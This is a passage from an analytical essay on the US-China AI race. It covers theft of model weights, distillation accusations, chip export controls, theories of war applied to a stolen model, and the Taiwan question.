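e > d ÷ (w + d).

With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the results are as follows.

| Laggard's chance of winning by gambling | Enmity above which it gambles |
|---|---|
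| 1% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.20 |

A hopeless laggard gambles only if it finds defeat nearly as bad as disaster. One with a decent chance gambles much sooner.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the model's account of the frustrated laggard. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Being ahead made them choose the unsafe option less often, and falling behind made them choose it more. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, however, and people playing a game for small stakes may not behave as governments would.

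Anthropic's description of China fits the dangerous kind of laggard rather well. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, plenty of data and cheap energy, and are held back only by a shortage of chips. A lead of 12 to 24 months over such a rival could make American laboratories more careful and Chinese ones more reckless. China might give up if the lead were much larger, but nobody can say how large it would have to be. The model also assumes that somebody eventually wins the race for good. If the race has no finish line, as Anthropic says, a laggard can try again later and has less reason to gamble now.

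Enmity is the only factor in the model that can raise the risk of disaster but never lower it, whatever the size of the gap. Stafford and colleagues therefore advise against using their result to argue for widening or narrowing gaps in general, and think building trust between rivals may do more good.

The danger of an AI race also depends on how much each side knows about the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival's abilities can make a race safer if the two sides turn out to be far apart, but if they are close, both may drop their precautions to win. A large lead therefore improves safety most when both sides know about it.

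### A lead that can be stolen

Every plan for a lasting lead assumes that the leader can keep rivals from stealing what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would be at risk whether or not it kept spies out. If spies can get in, China can keep pace and the project fails. If they can't, China may decide that only force will stop it. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few guarded places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

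Theft would cut a large lead by more than a small one. Suppose China can run a stolen model but not improve it, and always uses the better of its latest stolen copy and its own best model. The table gives China's average lag, depending on how far behind its own models are.

| Time between thefts | Own models 7 months behind | Own models 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| No thefts | 7 months | 18 months |
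| 3 years | 6.3 months | 13.5 months |
| 1 year | 5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Policies that held China's own models back by 18 months instead of seven would add 11 months to the American lead if there were no theft, but only one month on average if there were one successful theft a year. China would still see the export controls and hear the speeches about superiority, so the policies would provoke it almost as much while giving the United States far less protection.

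Anthropic's policy proposals address distillation and chips but not the theft of model weights. Aschenbrenner made the security of American laboratories a central part of his case. These figures support that emphasis, because chip controls and security are worth much more together than either is alone.

An undetected theft would also remove the clarity that Wohlforth's argument depends on, because Washington would still believe in a lead that Beijing knew was gone. Stafford and colleagues add that a state that expects its secrets to leak has a reason to use a new advantage before it disappears, even if that means taking more risks. A lead that isn't expected to last could therefore make its owner less patient rather than more.

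A government could also choose to share part of its lead. *The IAEA Solution*, another GovAI paper, models pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Whether such a pact can hold depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that expects to steal the discoveries has little reason to agree to a pact, because theft would give it the discoveries without having to promise anything.

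Chips are the part of the lead that a thief can't copy. If America really had 11 times as much compute as China, it would keep much of its economic advantage after a theft, but the extra compute wouldn't make its networks any safer from a small hacking unit.

In his later *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that the United States can stay preponderant only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China, and remains militarily engaged around the world. Controls on advanced chips are meant to slow China's AI development, but if AI becomes as important to growth as its developers expect, they will also slow China's economy. China would then have less to gain from accepting American dominance and a stronger reason to steal the models it can't build.

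## What do the theories predict after a theft, and what has happened so far?

If China stole the weights of the best American model, the theories would make different predictions about who might start a war and when. These predictions also depend on how long China's gain lasts. In the first of three cases, the copy goes out of date and the gap reopens within a year. In the second, the copy helps Chinese laboratories build later models, and the two countries stay level. In the third, China makes better use of the model than the United States does and pulls ahead.

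The last two cases assume that a lasting change in AI eventually changes national power. Without that assumption, power transition theory and balance-of-power theory make no prediction about these cases.

| Theory | The gap soon reopens | Lasting parity | The thief overtakes | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | No added risk | A dissatisfied thief attacks while the two are level | A dissatisfied thief attacks around the time it overtakes | The old leader attacks, or dissatisfied challengers repeatedly draw level without war |
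| Balance of power | The leader remains the likelier attacker, as before | Neither attacks | The thief attacks once it is clearly ahead | The two fight after settling at parity |
| Bargaining | The thief attacks during the gain, or the leader attacks afterwards to recover what it conceded | The thief attacks early, before its benefits catch up with its strength | The thief attacks whenever concessions lag behind its strength | War is as likely when benefits match power as when they don't |
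| Preventive war | Neither attacks | The leader attacks soon after discovering the theft, if it expects to keep falling | The leader attacks before the thief overtakes | A leader expects a deep, irreversible decline and never considers force |
| Nuclear revolution | Neither starts a major war | Neither starts a major war | Neither does, unless the new AI threatens a state's ability to retaliate | One side deliberately starts a major war although both can retaliate |

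### Where the predictions differ

A gain that fades within a year barely matters in power transition theory, and a leader that expects to be well ahead again soon has little reason for a preventive war. Powell's bargaining argument is less reassuring. It ties the risk of war to a mismatch between power and benefits, which a temporary gain can create both when it arrives and when it fades.

In the earlier worked example, a leak raised the challenger's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.5, and the leader's best offer was 0.45 of the benefits. Suppose the challenger accepts, leaving the leader with 0.55. Months later the copy is out of date and the challenger's chance is back at 0.3. The leader would now expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, which is more than it has, so it would have a reason to fight for what it gave away. A leader that foresees this will offer only things it can take back,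 such as a tariff suspension, and the challenger may refuse them for that reason.

The two oldest theories differ most under lasting parity, where one predicts war and the other predicts deterrence. Copeland's theory places the danger earlier, after the leader discovers the theft but before the thief gets any real benefit from the copy. By the time parity looks stable, the leader has no further decline to fear.

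If the thief overtakes the country it stole from, the two oldest theories both predict that the thief is the more likely attacker. Power transition theory predicts that the risk of war falls once the thief is far ahead, whereas balance-of-power theory predicts that it keeps growing with the thief's lead. If Japan, India and the European powers moved closer to Washington as China pulled ahead, that would be good evidence for the balance-of-power view of alliances, even without a war.

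The prediction in every row also depends on what leaders believe. A leader that thinks it has lost only some months of work to a theft has no motive for a preventive war, even if the theft later proves decisive.

### The shock of January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and DeepSeek published the weights. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its stock-market value. OpenAI said within days that it had evidence of distillation.

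The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems had been closing for some time before investors became alarmed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that it fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Beliefs about a rival can therefore change much faster than the rival's capabilities do. The discovery of a theft could change a government's beliefs just as quickly, and officials in Washington would have more reason than investors to fear what else they had missed.

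Abiri also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in a speech in Paris the following month that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Vance may have meant stolen weights, but in the quoted passage he didn't name a country or say how the AI was stolen.

### Distillation or stolen weights?

The later accusations were more specific and concerned distillation. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of putting 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to resemble an ordinary heavy user's. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by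 new, disguised methods.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Asia Times quotes him as admitting that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A copy of the weights would, so the loss Kratsios described is smaller than the loss from the theft in any of the three cases.

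Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* shows that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill then before Congress, deals with "model extraction attacks", such as distillation. The bill's title and newspapers both referred to theft, so a reader who saw only the headlines might misread the accusation and conclude that China already had the American models themselves.

In July Kratsios made a further accusation against Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, switching between methods of access to avoid detection, and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI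 models* (2026) reports. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.)

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that say they are victims. They can see their customers' accounts but not their rivals' training runs, so they can more easily show that someone collected answers in bulk than how much those answers helped. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory.

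### Beijing's replies

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ AI theft*. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) quotes an embassy statement that attributed China's progress to the country's own effort and to international cooperation.

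The commerce ministry went further in September, after several American agencies issued a joint advisory on the subject. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral practice that American companies also use. The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

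The ministry both rejected the charge and defended the practice. The defence has some force, since developers everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper ones. But it doesn't address the complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts to obtain the answers.

### What did Washington do?

The immediate response to distillation was mostly investigation and warnings. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before his memorandum, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible. It would allow but not require the president to impose sanctions on them. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese companies, and it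 sent a formal message to Beijing.

The stronger measures concerned chips, but not all of them tightened controls. In January 2026, before the accusations, the Commerce Department had loosened its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with a review of each case. In November the department tightened control over foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

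Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two governments.

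Soon afterwards the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over concern that it had diverted chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The blacklisting was therefore not a penalty for distillation.

The chip rule may slow China's next models considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that curbs on distillation mainly affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on rented chips affect the long training runs that produce new ones. But operators that already rent out chips have until 17 February 2027 to obtain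 permission, so the full effect hadn't appeared by early December.

A US rule of January 2025 introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulations formally rescinded it, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. The control would have done little against spies, who would have ignored the licence requirement. A memorandum Trump signed in 2026 is more relevant to theft. It directs military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

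### Talking while tightening

The two governments kept negotiating throughout. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, and in September they announced a further exchange for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Neither quoted passage mentions theft or distillation. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

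The channel could help in a crisis after a theft, though the governments seem to have designed it for another purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would likely use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. If the agent was running on a stolen copy, Beijing would have to choose between warning Washington and concealing the theft. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreement, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

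*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced its chip rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to see Xi again. The United States was combining economic pressure with diplomacy, as one would expect from a leading state that considers its losses manageable. That behaviour fits Copeland's theory, but it also fits the theory of the nuclear revolution, and a desire to protect American companies would explain much of it without either theory.

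### What did players do in RAND's exercises?

Exercises can put officials in situations that haven't happened yet. In RAND's "Two Moonshots", participants play the president's senior security advisers, with one person leading the discussion as National Security Advisor. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government help.

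Predd and colleagues summarise six runs. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

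They also struggled to decide which technical claims to believe, and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last. After a theft, officials would need to make the same judgement about the stolen copy. Much of their information would probably come from the company it was stolen from, which might want to play down the damage or get public money to repair it.

The exercise is limited as evidence about war, most importantly because nobody steals a model in it. Players recommend policies for one government, so there is no Chinese team to retaliate or offer a deal, and the story ends after two turns. Six discussions of a single scenario also can't show how often real officials would choose force. Still, the players' disagreement suggests that even people reading the same reports wouldn't agree on how the United States should respond to a theft.

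### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of such a theft is fictional. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American company's model in early 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory, but they do little damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

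Abiri cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights could wipe out a safety advantage and how a faster race could push governments towards coercion. The writers chose both the theft and the response, so the story can't support the preventive-war argument, however closely it matches that argument. It is still useful for finding assumptions to check. For instance, retaliation fails in the story because the Chinese laboratory is well defended, so a reader who expects weaker defences should expect a different outcome.

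### Why Taiwan?

The United States and China are more likely to fight over Taiwan than over an AI lead, which no army can seize and keep up to date. Beijing claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the United States arms Taiwan without saying clearly whether it would fight to defend the island. A shift in power from any source could change what each government is prepared to risk there.

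A stolen model might also matter more in a conflict over Taiwan than it does to national power as a whole. The outcome could depend on the first few weeks, when American forces would have to cross an ocean and coordinate over networks that Chinese hackers would attack. A small team with a stolen copy could help China during those weeks. This might noticeably raise China's chance of taking the island without changing its share of the world's economic output.

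Concessions over Taiwan are also hard to make because most would strengthen Beijing in later bargaining. If Washington stopped selling weapons to Taiwan, for example, an invasion would become easier. Taiwan's government and voters might refuse any deal that Washington and Beijing reached without them.

A short-lived advantage from theft is hard to exploit deliberately because preparation uses up the time. Suppose the copy gives China an advantage for seven months, and adapting it for military use takes three. Four months would remain, which would be too few if China then needed six to assemble an invasion force. A blockade would need less preparation.

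The greater danger is that a theft coincides with a crisis that is already under way. If serious crises over Taiwan came once every ten years on average and lasted two months, the chance that one would overlap a given four-month window would be about 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented too, and a theft that made Beijing bolder could itself start a crisis.)

Chips add another motive for China to invade Taiwan. TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's AI processors there, according to Tom's Hardware. If China had stolen the weights but lacked chips, it would have more reason to want those factories. But it could hardly count on capturing them in working order, and they depend on foreign machines and materials that an invader would probably lose.

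Destroying the chip factories is easier than using them. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, they might accept a war that cut off both countries' chip supply, because the United States would lose more. A successful theft weakens this motive as long as the copy keeps China close to the United States in AI capability. Export controls strengthen the motive, because a country that can't buy the chips loses less when production stops.

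### Why does peace so far settle so little?

The United States and China haven't gone to war since the DeepSeek shock, but that is consistent with every theory in the table. The public accusations concern distillation rather than stolen weights, and China remains some months behind. This looks most like the first case, in which most of the theories predict little added danger. Even if spies have secretly taken a model, peace would be unsurprising, because the leading state can't start a preventive war over a theft it hasn't noticed.

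Two years is also too short to distinguish between theories that all treat great wars as rare. Suppose one theory implies a 1 per cent risk of war each year and another implies 3 per cent. The chance of peace from January 2025 to early December 2026 would be about 98 per cent under the first and 94 per cent under the second. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should now favour the first by 51 to 49, and after ten peaceful years would still favour it by only 55 to 45.

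A war over Taiwan wouldn't necessarily settle the argument either. Organski's followers could attribute it to a dissatisfied challenger near parity. But fear of decline would explain the war better if Chinese leaders had attacked because they expected American AI to leave them permanently behind, even though China was the rising state by most other measures. The two explanations differ in what Chinese leaders expected to happen if they waited.
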